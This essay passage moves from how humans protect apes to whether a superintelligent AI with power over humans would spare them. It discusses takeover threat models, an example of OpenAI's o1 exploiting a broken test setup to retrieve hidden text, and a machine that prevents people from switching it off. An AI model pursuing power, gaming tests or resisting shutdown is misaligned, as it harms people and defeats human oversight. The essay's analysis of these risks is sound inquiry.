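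Sympathy declines too gradually with evolutionary distance to explain the law by itself. The European Union almost completely bans research on great apes but allows it on monkeys, although the two are close together on a scale that runs all the way to plants. The ancestors of chimpanzees separated from ours around six or seven million years ago, and those of macaques perhaps 25 to 30 million. Legislators seem to have banned research where people felt strong sympathy and would give up little by acting on it.

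In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), by Matti Wilks, the psychologist Lucius Caviola and others, 622 children and adults chose whom to save in imaginary emergencies. Almost all the adults would save one person rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Many of the children, who were five to nine years old, valued a dog's life as much as a person's. The adults may have valued a dog's life at less than a hundredth of a person's, or they may have felt that no number of dogs would outweigh one person.

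Differences in intelligence explain only part of this preference. *Humans first* (2022), by Caviola and three colleagues, describes six studies with 2,217 participants. Most favoured humans even over animals described as having equal or greater mental capacities. In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (2021), which covers ten studies and 4,662 participants, people were more willing to sacrifice a few animals to save many animals than to sacrifice a few humans to save many humans. Participants thus gave animals' lives some weight, but did not rule out sacrificing an individual animal. The Institute of Medicine's committee reasoned similarly about chimpanzees, since it would have allowed an experiment with a large enough benefit.

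People's sympathy for apes also depends on how apes are presented. In an experiment by Kara Schroepfer and colleagues (2011), 165 participants watched a series of advertisements that included either chimpanzees performing in commercials, wild chimpanzees, or an appeal for chimpanzee conservation. They could then give part of their payment to a conservation charity. Participants who saw the performing chimpanzees donated least often and were less likely to know that chimpanzees were endangered. People may find a performing chimpanzee likeable without becoming more willing to pay for its protection.

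### The trade in live apes

People's fondness for apes directly harms them through the trade in live apes. Private zoos and pet owners want infants, and an infant's family will usually defend it, so hunters may kill several adults to take a single infant. The buyer may be fond of the infant and never see the killings.

All great apes are in Appendix I of the CITES convention, which effectively bans commercial trade in them. The CITES secretariat's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2025) reports that 19 governments recorded 66 seizures of apes or their body parts between 2016 and 2023. The entries add up to 91 live animals, 47 of them in just two entries.

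Governments evidently miss or fail to report many cases. They recorded 26 seizures of great apes from 2020 to 2023. The Pan African Sanctuary Alliance found 183 seizures of African primates in the same period, of which chimpanzees made up 37 percent, according to ATTA's *Report finds 6,000 African primates traded internationally* (2026). That would be about 68 chimpanzee seizures. The number of apes that reach a buyer is even less certain. *Major live wildlife seizures made in Egypt, Nigeria and India in 2026* (2026), by PEGAS, a group that campaigns against the trade, cites an expert estimate that up to ten shipments succeed for every one that officials intercept.

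The same group reports that in May 2026 inspectors at Cairo airport seized three sedated infant chimpanzees from a passenger bound for India. It also reports that in August Nigerian customs officers seized 48 animals, including four young chimpanzees and two infant gorillas, from a vehicle north of Kano.

Dealers can also traffic wild-caught apes using permits that falsely describe them as captive-bred, because zoos may exchange captive-bred apes. The allAfrica article *Great Apes Are Humans' Closest Relatives, but Many Are Endangered* says Guinea reportedly exported about 150 apes to China in the late 2000s, although Guinea has no known ape-breeding facility. The head of Guinea's CITES office was later sentenced to 18 months in prison for selling fraudulent permits, but the president pardoned him.

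CITES officials have recently raised similar questions about Vantara, a very large private animal collection in India. According to Liptovszky, the officials' report covers chimpanzees that arrived as captive animals from countries not known to breed them, and a bonobo from Iraq. Vantara says all its transfers were legal, and an investigation for India's Supreme Court found no wrongdoing. The CITES secretariat recommended suspending imports of endangered species to India, but governments dropped the recommendation in November 2025. Dawn's *After Ambani zoo probe, wildlife body reverses call to curb animal imports* reports that India, the United States, Japan and Brazil were among the countries that called it premature, and that some saw no evidence of illegal imports. India must still report back in 2026, according to Mongabay India's *CITES withdraws recommendation to suspend trade of endangered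 species to India* (2025).

Governments approved a task force on great ape trafficking at the same round of meetings, according to PEGAS's *CITES CoP20 in Samarkand approves creation of a Great Apes Enforcement Task* (2025). CITES reports that an earlier ape task force met in Kenya in 2006. The convention's standing committee has great apes on its agenda again for November 2026.

### Taboos

Local taboos, such as the one against eating chimpanzees in coastal Gabon, can protect apes without police or money, even though people who observe them give up a source of meat. But a taboo on killing apes doesn't necessarily come from sympathy for them.

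In parts of western Cameroon, some people believe that certain villagers' lives are tied to a gorilla's, so killing the animal also kills the person. A hunter who believes this spares gorillas to protect his neighbours. At Bossou in Guinea, the Manon people regard the local chimpanzees as connected with their ancestors, and have tolerated them near the village even when they take crops. Around Wamba in the Democratic Republic of Congo, people traditionally don't eat bonobos, and some of their stories describe bonobos as relatives of humans.

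These customs have worked for generations in places where governments did little, but they restrain only the people who follow them, and only from the acts they forbid. During the Congolese wars, armed outsiders who did not share the taboo came to Wamba, and several groups of bonobos disappeared. At Bossou, the chimpanzees declined from causes the taboo did not cover. Farmland cut their patch of forest off from others, a respiratory disease killed several in 2003, and the group shrank from about twenty to fewer than ten.

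### Can an ape have rights?

Most laws that protect apes restrict what people may do, and few give apes rights of their own. In 2008, a Spanish parliamentary committee backed a resolution in favour of rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture for great apes, but no statute followed. A 2023 animal welfare law gave the Spanish government three months to present a great ape bill, but it missed the deadline. In New Zealand, officials may approve research on a great ape only if it serves that animal or its species. If the research is meant to serve the species, its benefits must also outweigh the harm.

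American campaigners have tried the courts instead. In December 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, led by the lawyer Steven Wise, asked a New York court for a writ of habeas corpus on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee who lived in a cage in Gloversville. The writ orders whoever is holding a prisoner to justify the detention, and it is available only to a "person". Wise argued that a person need not be a human being, since the law already counts companies as persons for some purposes. He wanted the court to recognise Tommy's right to liberty and send him to a sanctuary.

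An appeals court refused in 2014, reasoning that rights come with responsibilities and that a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties or answer for its actions. Wise tried again and lost. New York's highest court declined to hear the case in 2018, and Tommy never reached a sanctuary. One of the court's judges, Eugene Fahey, agreed with the result but criticised the reasoning about duties. He wrote that a chimpanzee is certainly "not merely a thing", and pointed out that human infants and adults in comas can't bear duties either, yet nobody doubts that a court may protect their liberty.

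Later American cases ended the same way. New York's highest court ruled five to two in 2022 that an elephant named Happy could not use habeas corpus, and a Michigan appeals court rejected a claim on behalf of seven zoo chimpanzees in 2025. Two research chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, also lost in court but moved to a sanctuary in 2018 because the centre that owned them had decided to retire its chimpanzees.

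The main exception came in Argentina in November 2016, when Judge María Alejandra Mauricio granted a writ of habeas corpus for Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in the Mendoza zoo after her companions died. The judge declared Cecilia a non-human subject of rights and ordered the zoo to send her to a sanctuary in Brazil, where Cecilia arrived in 2017. The decision was based partly on Cecilia's nature as a living being and partly on the community's right to its natural heritage. A judge in Buenos Aires had reached a similar conclusion about an orangutan, Sandra, in 2015. Both apes got better homes, but the rulings did not free other captive apes.

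### Hume on creatures that cannot resist

The New York court's argument about duties resembles one made by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that justice, by which he meant mainly the rules of property and promises, exists only because it is useful. He thought people need such rules when goods are moderately scarce, when people have limited generosity, and when they can hurt one another. If a neighbour can take revenge, both sides do better by respecting each other's property.

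Hume then imagined a species living among humans that was rational but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never make humans "feel the effects of their resentment". Humans would gain nothing from following rules of justice toward these creatures, so the rules would not apply, and the creatures would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them. The "laws of humanity" would still require "gentle usage", because humans can feel for others. Hume thought animals were plainly in this situation. Because the imaginary species is rational, the argument doesn't depend on apes being less clever than people. It would also apply to humans if they became helpless before something stronger.

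In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier developed a stricter version. He argued that rational people who cared only about doing well for themselves would still agree to limits on their own behaviour if each of them gained from those limits.

Suppose two farmers can each steal grain worth 10 from the other, but the victim loses 15 because the thief tramples some of the crop. If both steal, each ends up 5 worse off, so both gain from a rule against theft. Suppose instead that a farmer can gain 10 by clearing a forest, while the gorillas in it can take at most 1 from his field. He comes out 9 ahead without a rule and would gain nothing from mutual restraint, so he would refuse an agreement even if gorillas could understand and keep one. Gauthier accepted this consequence and placed animals "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". On his view, fondness for apes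 is a preference, and someone who lacks it has no reason to respect them.

The strongest reply is that this theory denies protection to those who need it most. Gauthier's phrase also covers some severely disabled people. Their relatives may insist on protecting them, but a disabled person without relatives would then have no claim. The theory also makes what we owe others depend on weapons. If one people acquires guns and another has none, the second loses its claim to justice although nothing about its members has changed. Hume himself recognized this danger, writing that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Brian Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), objected that rules based on bargaining strength are not what people mean by justice. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argued that animals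 are owed justice because they have lives that can go well or badly, whatever they can offer or threaten.

A follower of Hume can answer that Hume was explaining where rules of justice come from, and that sympathy still rules out cruelty. This reply seems right as an account of what the strong owe the weak. But sympathy tends to be weakest toward distant or unfamiliar victims, and a person who has little of it cannot get more from someone else. How people have treated apes cannot settle what the strong owe the weak, because people can fail to do what they owe, but it can show which account best describes their behaviour.

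### Which account fits the apes?

Hume's account fits best. Apes keep their forests only as long as people let them, and Rwanda's government took back part of its gorilla park when it wanted the land for farming. If people had treated apes as having a claim to justice, they would have protected them even when that conflicted with human interests. Instead, governments banned experiments on apes after most of the useful ones had ended, and Europe kept an exception in case it needed apes again. But self-interest alone doesn't explain why Americans paid to house chimpanzees they no longer used.

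Hume pictured weaker creatures as depending directly on the kindness of whoever had power over them. Apes now depend less on this, because law lets people who sympathize with them restrain people who don't. The customs officers at Kano did not need to care about gorillas to stop the vehicle, because they had orders based on an agreement between governments. Gauthier's theory explains why humans of roughly equal power keep such agreements, including those about apes. But the apes are not parties to these agreements and cannot complain when somebody breaks them. In Guinea, the official who issued the permits was the one selling them, and other people had to get him arrested.

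## What gave humans their power over apes?

Apes depend on human sympathy, human law and their usefulness to humans only because humans gained power over them. In his gorilla problem, Russell attributes that power to intelligence, and if he is right, a more intelligent machine might gain the same power over humans. But humans also differ from apes in that they talk, cooperate with strangers and use discoveries made centuries ago.

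### What small children do better than apes

Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes. The extra brain might make humans better at every kind of thinking, from remembering to planning. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this idea against the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*. According to that hypothesis, young humans differ from other apes mainly in their skill at communicating with other people and learning from them, and they use that skill to learn everything else.

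If humans are simply cleverer than apes, children who can talk but have not started school should beat apes at everything. If the cultural hypothesis is right, they should be ahead only at social tasks. The team gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at an Indonesian care centre. Ten tasks involved physical objects and six involved other individuals. The table gives both averages and results for some individual tasks.

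| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

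The largest gap by far was in copying. That score makes up a third of the social average, although it comes from only three trials per participant. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

Some of the children's lead on the social tasks may be due to the test itself, because the apes had to learn from a human. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same tasks, apes did about equally well with a human partner and with another ape. The children also did better at three physical tasks that required working out a cause before acting, so the researchers allow that humans may be distinctive in understanding hidden causes generally, including other people's thoughts.

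The children's age limits what the study can show about power, since two-and-a-half-year-olds do not dominate chimpanzees. Human adults reason about physical objects far better than apes do, but the study can't show how much of that advantage comes from years of learning and how much from brain growth after that age.

Adult humans don't always outperform chimpanzees either. At Kyoto University, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu beat university students at remembering the positions of numerals that flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. People later caught up with him after practising the task. Humans evidently did not need to beat chimpanzees at every mental task to gain power over them.

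### Knowledge that builds up

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks people give individual intelligence too much credit. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that humans became powerful through *cumulative culture*, knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. The introduction to his 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, mentions marooned European explorers who starved where foragers had thrived for thousands of years.

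One of Henrich's cases is Robert Burke's 1860 expedition across Australia. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, neither advanced technology nor long exposure to the local environment helped the expedition. Burke and his companion William Wills ate nardoo, a fern that can destroy vitamin B1 in the body. The local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare it safely. Both explorers died, but a third man, John King, survived by living with the Yandruwandha until rescuers came.

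Clever people sometimes do worse by thinking for themselves than by copying others. Bitter manioc is a root that contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it at length. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste cause serious harm in the long term. A cook who judged by taste and immediate effects would skip some of the steps as a waste of time and slowly poison her family. Cooks who do as their mothers did avoid this without knowing why the steps matter.

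In 2004 Henrich published a mathematical model of how a skill such as boat-building improves or decays. Everyone in a group of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled member. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but the results vary by an amount β, so a few learners may surpass the person they copied. From one generation to the next, the group's average skill changes by:

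change in skill = β × (0.58 + ln *N*) − α

Here ln *N* is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. A larger group improves faster because it has more chances of a lucky improvement. If α is seven times β, the skill improves in any group of more than about 600 learners. If copying is worse, so that α is twelve times β, the group needs more than 90,000. These ratios are only illustrations, but a moderate difference in copying ability can determine whether a group accumulates knowledge or loses it. Chimpanzees live in communities of a few dozen to about two hundred and copy poorly, so in this model they would not accumulate knowledge.

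Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the Australian mainland about 12,000 years ago. Its people seem to have stopped making bone tools and catching fish, and he thinks their population was too small to keep up such skills. Other researchers dispute both the evidence that skills were lost and his explanation.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes that grow up with humans do not become like them. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home as if she were a child. After years of effort she could say about four words, whereas a human child in the same home would have learned to speak, and later to read.

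Apes can invent and cooperate. Discover's "A Security Camera Caught Two Gorillas Forming a 'Living Ladder'" describes a gorilla in an Israeli zoo who stood on her half-sister's back to break off a branch 15 feet up. Nobody had trained them. Keepers recorded this three times in four years, always with the same two gorillas in the same roles. Humans regularly teach tricks like this to others, who improve on them and eventually build a ladder.

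Intelligence and culture therefore both seem to have been necessary. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* (Miu and Morgan, 2020) reports a similar result from a computer simulation. On hard tasks, the most successful populations consisted of highly intelligent individuals who seldom invented anything and mostly combined what others already knew. This is only a simulation, but it explains how intelligence could matter a great deal even if most people rarely use it to invent.

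### Modern brains, long before farms

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, and they come from people whose brains were about as large as ours, though somewhat different in shape. People began farming only about 12,000 years ago, so for more than 95 percent of the species' history, everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Writing began about 5,000 years ago. In his book *Better without AI*, David Chapman concludes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years.

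Even without farms or metal, hunters probably helped to wipe out most of the large animals of Australia and New Guinea at least 40,000 years ago. Even a small camp on Borneo could eventually have exterminated the orangutans around it. No chimpanzee community has ever had a comparable effect on other large animals over so wide an area.

Those hunters already had fire, spears and knowledge handed down over many generations, so their success does not show how much they owed to brains and how much to culture. They also lived in a different kind of society. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that living with unrelated people and moving often between camps let hunter-gatherers spread and combine skills, which helped culture accumulate.

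The evidence is easier to interpret for the last 12,000 years, when humans went from spears to rifles, roads and chainsaws. Nobody has found a change in the brain over that period large enough to account for this increase in power, so it must have come mostly from larger populations and accumulated knowledge. Intelligence explains why humans and not chimpanzees were able to accumulate that knowledge, but intelligence took hundreds of thousands of years to produce the present difference in power. An AI might need far less time, since it would start with what humans have already learned.

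### A sample of one

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the comparison shows a general pattern. Humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and dominate them, but that is a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees do not reshape the forest to keep leopards out. The post's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no pattern of cleverer animals wiping out or controlling less clever ones. Carlsmith made the same point about chimpanzees and mice.

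The author attributes humans' power over apes to a threshold that no other animal has crossed. Another threshold might separate humans from advanced AI, but the author has seen no reason to be, say, 90 percent confident that one does.

This is a good objection to the idea that power rises steadily with intelligence. It is weaker evidence that a superintelligence would not dominate humans, because chimpanzees, leopards and mice are all below the threshold. We cannot infer from their relations what happens when both parties can accumulate knowledge and one is much better at it.

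Readers of the post suggested several candidates for the human threshold, including weapons, stored food and large-scale cooperation. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, looks for it in the brain. He proposes that vertebrate intelligence has four levels, found in rodents, non-human primates, humans and cetaceans (whales and dolphins), which differ in how the brain is organised and not just in its size. Part of his evidence is that human neurons have fewer ion channels, the pores that carry electrical signals, than the pattern in nine other mammals predicts, which he thinks frees energy for long-range connections. The proposal is speculative, and neuron counts fit it poorly, because a human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. Even if Wack is right, having a separate level of intelligence did not protect whales from people with ships and harpoons.

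A few of the replies to the post list advantages that software has over people:

- A human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, while an AI could copy itself within seconds or minutes.
- AI systems already absorb far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.
- One system could combine expert knowledge of many fields, so a result in one field would not wait years for someone in another to notice it.
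- An AI doesn't have to age or die, and people can run it faster or in more copies by adding computers.

AIs could copy knowledge exactly, which in Henrich's model reduces α, the skill lost in copying, to zero, and only the supply of computers would limit the number of learners. An AI could therefore be extremely good at what made humans powerful. The original poster accepts this but doubts that the gap would be as wide as that between humans and chimpanzees, since humans accumulate knowledge too. Another commenter agrees that only speed would separate AIs from humans.

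But speed may be enough. One reader imagines waking for one day a month while everyone else lives normally. After twelve such days, a year of news, inventions and decisions has passed, and the sleeper has had almost no say in it. A lead in accumulated knowledge has also been decisive in human history without any difference in brains. British settlers, for example, took Tasmania within about thirty years from people just as intelligent as they were. Humans could become helpless without a second threshold, though one would make that more likely.

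### Yudkowsky and Chollet

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet used the importance of culture to argue against runaway AI. An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one, and so on until machines far surpass humans. Chollet argued that a mind can do little without a suitable body, upbringing and civilisation. He wrote that children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in our society, would probably achieve no more than a smart person.

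Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He repeatedly applied Chollet's arguments to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's intelligence also depends on its body, its group and its surroundings, but this did not stop humans from becoming much more capable than chimpanzees. He wrote that an argument that rules out superhuman AI must not also rule out humans.

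Yudkowsky thought human geniuses were poor evidence about the limits of intelligence, since all humans have nearly the same kind of brain. John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his speed of thought, did not have a brain 100 times larger than other people's or one that ran a million times faster. Nor does the case of children raised without human company show that most human ability comes from a child's surroundings. Yudkowsky pointed out that children have almost always grown up among people, so human brains could evolve to depend on that company.

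The chimpanzee test works well against Chollet's claim that surroundings set a hard limit on intelligence. It works less well against Henrich, who has a specific explanation for how humans got ahead of chimpanzees, namely accumulated knowledge. If he is right, how fast an AI could match or exceed humans would depend on how fast it could accumulate knowledge of its own.

Yudkowsky's best evidence on that question is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It started with only the rules and none of the knowledge humans had accumulated over many centuries of study, and within three days it played better than they did. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in days. An AI developing a new medicine would sometimes have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. That would slow it down, though it might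 still be faster than people.

Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. He takes this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently. The game does show that a crowd can lose to one person, but Kasparov had the help of culture, since he had spent his life studying earlier masters' games. An AI trained on human writing would draw on culture in roughly the same way.

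### Which abilities become power?

The writer Mike Brock argues in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) that the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness but does not establish which capacities would put humans in the same position. Anyone who makes the argument has to say what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Brock thinks podcast guests usually skip this step. They go from "better at a task" to "generally smarter" to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing" as if these were one claim.

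He is right that "smarter" can refer to several abilities, and even careful definitions differ. Chollet has defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, while Bostrom's working definition is roughly how well it finds means to an end. A system could do well by one definition and badly by the other.

However, the criticism does not apply to the longer versions of the argument, which specify abilities that could give an AI power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists several, including strategic planning, persuasion, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Ngo names coordination and advanced technology. People can still dispute whether an AI would have these abilities.

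Brock also doubts that software has experiences or interests of its own, and notes that a machine's resistance to being switched off would not prove that it fears death. This matters for what people owe machines but much less for the question of power, because a machine that reliably prevented people from switching it off would be just as hard to control if it felt nothing.

Part of his question is already settled, because current AI systems can take in accumulated human knowledge on a large scale, and companies run many copies of the same model at once. This sets them apart from chimpanzees, which could not absorb what humans knew. But much of what AI systems know came from people. One LessWrong commenter doubts that someone with today's methods and computers could have trained a very capable language model in 1950, when there was no internet to train it on. And although the copies start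 out identical, in most current systems what one copy learns later reaches the others only if that copy writes it down where they can read it, or if a company trains the next model on it.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against ranking all minds on a single scale of intelligence. On its account, excellent results on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify assuming broad ability. Foolish mistakes don't prove a lack of broad ability either, because even the most capable AI systems may sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to people. The comparison with apes supports this second point. Toddlers were much worse than chimpanzees at using a stick, yet humans control the chimpanzees' future. An AI with conspicuous weaknesses could likewise become powerful if it were strong in the abilities that matter.

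How well AI can act outside computers is also unsettled. Humans took the apes' forests with axes, guns and bulldozers, and they needed hands to make and use them. Rogers (2026), in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*, reports that the company wants its Gemini model to control many different robots, including humanoid ones, which will test whether its intelligence also works in the physical world. Until robots can mine, build and make repairs without help, an AI will need people to do that work or to keep its machines running, whereas humans never needed apes for anything comparable.

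## Would an AI that cared little or nothing about humans let them live?

An AI with the kind of power over humans that humans have over apes might hate people, but most of those who worry about such an AI expect it to be indifferent. Indifference can sound fairly safe, because humans were mostly indifferent to apes for thousands of years and the apes survived in forests that few people had a use for.

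In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that a superintelligence indifferent to humans would kill everyone. He assumes that it has goals it can pursue further with more energy and matter. Plants, animals and people contain energy, so the AI would get slightly more done by burning them as fuel. A common objection is that the rest of the solar system holds far more energy than life on Earth does. Soares replies that the AI would use both, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect.

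The AI might not need to attack humans to kill them. Soares imagines it surrounding the Sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere. If the collectors caught all the light, Earth would freeze. He adds that the AI would have a further reason to get rid of humans, because people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival.

Soares recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning the living things on a square metre of the Earth's surface gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. This is about right for land. All living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them would release about 2 × 10²² joules. But the Sun gives off that much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A completely indifferent AI would still take the energy in living things if collecting it were worth the effort. An AI with even a faint reason to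 leave them alone would lose almost nothing by doing so.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, thinks more ordinary damage is more likely. In a comment on Soares's essay, he wrote that the by-products of rapid industrial growth could wreck Earth's climate well before anyone enclosed the Sun. Nearly all the energy that factories and computers use ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about one six-thousandth as much power as Earth absorbs from the Sun. If AI-run industry started from that level and doubled its energy use every year, after about 13 years it would produce as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the planet by nearly 50 degrees Celsius, even without further warming from melting ice or added water vapour. The harm would be incidental, like the clearing of orangutans' forest for oil palm.

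The argument fails if the AI wants only a little. An AI content with one solar panel in the woods would have no use for the rest of Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers that no company would stop at building such an AI, because a more determined one would earn more money. His example of such determination is OpenAI's 2024 model o1. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test's setup, used it to launch a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the text.

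This example is better evidence that an AI will persist at a task than that it will keep wanting more resources, since o1 had nothing more to gain once it had the text. Yudkowsky also argues more generally that an AI with a hundred goals probably has at least one that it could always achieve a little better with more energy, and that a lazy AI might find that building a hard-working successor takes the least effort. Both arguments are plausible, though nobody can test them on a superintelligence yet. If there were many AIs, one that wanted ever more resources would be enough to cause the damage unless the others stopped it.

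### Cows and horses

Soares considers the objection that humans don't kill all the cows. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, far more than there would be if people had no use for them. He answers that people keep cows because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow good beef cheaply, the number of cattle may collapse. A superintelligence could find a better use for the matter in a human body much sooner than people will find one for the matter in a cow.

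Something like this has already happened to horses. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when cars and tractors were starting to spread, and about 3 million by 1960, a fall of almost 90 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this collapse in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They put the loss at more than 80 percent from a peak around 1910, and add that horses still had some work after the decline, on farms and in sport.

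The United States now has perhaps 7 million horses, including those not kept on farms, and most of their owners keep them for riding, sport or company. Soares agrees that horses survive largely because people like them, and says that an AI that liked having humans around would spare them too. The supplement also warns that even horse lovers might stop keeping real horses if they could buy artificial ones that were cheaper, more fun to ride and more affectionate.

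Horses are good evidence that usefulness stops protecting an animal when something better comes along, as happened with laboratory chimpanzees, but weaker evidence that a useless population dies out. Owners decide how many foals are born, and a horse lives 25 to 30 years, so numbers fall within decades if owners stop breeding them. Humans and wild apes breed without help, so an AI that had no use for people would still have to take or spoil something they needed before the human population fell.

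### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepts that a completely indifferent AI with enough power would probably kill people. But he doubts that the AI would be completely indifferent, and thinks a tiny amount of care would be enough to change the outcome. He guesses that killing all humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources.

Most of that gain would come from speed. He estimates that keeping Earth fit for people might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. During that month, some distant galaxies would pass permanently beyond the AI's reach because the universe is expanding. By one common estimate, about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies is lost each year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion.

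Humans spend far more than a trillionth of their income on things they barely care about. A trillionth of the world's income is roughly $100 a year, and Christiano points out that people would collectively pay much more than that to preserve the environment, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. People also care a little about weaker creatures, and not only about how they look. Given the choice, they would rather a cow got what it wanted. Christiano estimates that humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to satisfying the preferences of weak creatures.

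From this he argues that it would be strange to be sure an AI is a million times less kind than people are. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they have some kindness. An AI will probably have a large, messy mix of preferences, as humans do, and there are many ways such a mix could include a little concern for whoever is already there.

A sample of one is as weak here as it was for the claim that intelligence brings power. Christiano uses it only to move people from expecting near-certain death to expecting something like even odds, and it may be enough for that. But he recognises that if sparing people takes almost no resources, a slight dislike of them would matter as much as a slight kindness. One participant in a later discussion asked why an AI with a trillionth of human kindness would not also have a trillionth of the human desire for power over others.

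### When sparing humans is worth the cost

Christiano's argument amounts to a rule. Let *w* be the weight that the stronger party gives to the weaker party's survival, as a fraction of everything it cares about. Let *c* be the share of its other aims that it must give up to let the weaker party live. If it achieves its other aims in proportion to its resources, then:

value of sparing = (1 − *w*) × (1 − *c*) + *w*

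value of not sparing = 1 − *w*

Sparing is better when *w* is greater than *c* × (1 − *w*). For a tiny *w*, this is almost exactly the same as:

**spare if *w* > *c***

Soares argues from indifference: if the stronger party gives no weight to the weaker one's survival (*w* = 0), it will spare the weaker only if it loses nothing by doing so or gains from it. Christiano replies that the stronger party would lose so little by sparing the weaker (*c*) that almost any positive *w* exceeds it.

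Earth's sunlight gives a definite number for *c*. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,400 kilometres at a distance of 150 million kilometres. The Sun shines in every direction, so the share that Earth catches is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere of that larger radius:

*c* = 6,400² ÷ (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 4.5 parts in ten billion

An AI that gave human survival a weight of one in a billion would leave Earth its sunlight, because that weight is about twice the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. It would take the sunlight if the weight were one in ten billion, which is smaller than that fraction.

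Yudkowsky compares this share with $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could afford to give a stranger $77, but his wealth is no reason to expect him to do so unless he also wants to. This is a good argument against the claim Yudkowsky is addressing, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. It doesn't refute Christiano's argument, because Christiano agrees that the AI must care a little and disputes only how much.

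Yudkowsky notes that an AI that did want people alive would hardly need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone. The table applies the rule to that case and two others.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Would a weight of one in a billion cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 2 parts in a quadrillion | Yes |
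| The light that reaches Earth | 4.5 parts in ten billion | Yes |
| An open hole in collectors at Mercury's distance | 14 parts in a million | No |

The lowest estimate of the energy needed to keep humans alive leaves out the energy wasted in growing food. With only that much energy, people would be living in shelters on a frozen planet.

The figure in the last row is high because light reaches Earth from the Sun's whole face. A hole in collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun would therefore have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, and most of the light passing through it would miss Earth. An AI could avoid most of this loss by using mirrors to send Earth its usual share. If the AI cared only slightly about humans, their survival might depend on whether it bothered to look for a design that wasted less light.

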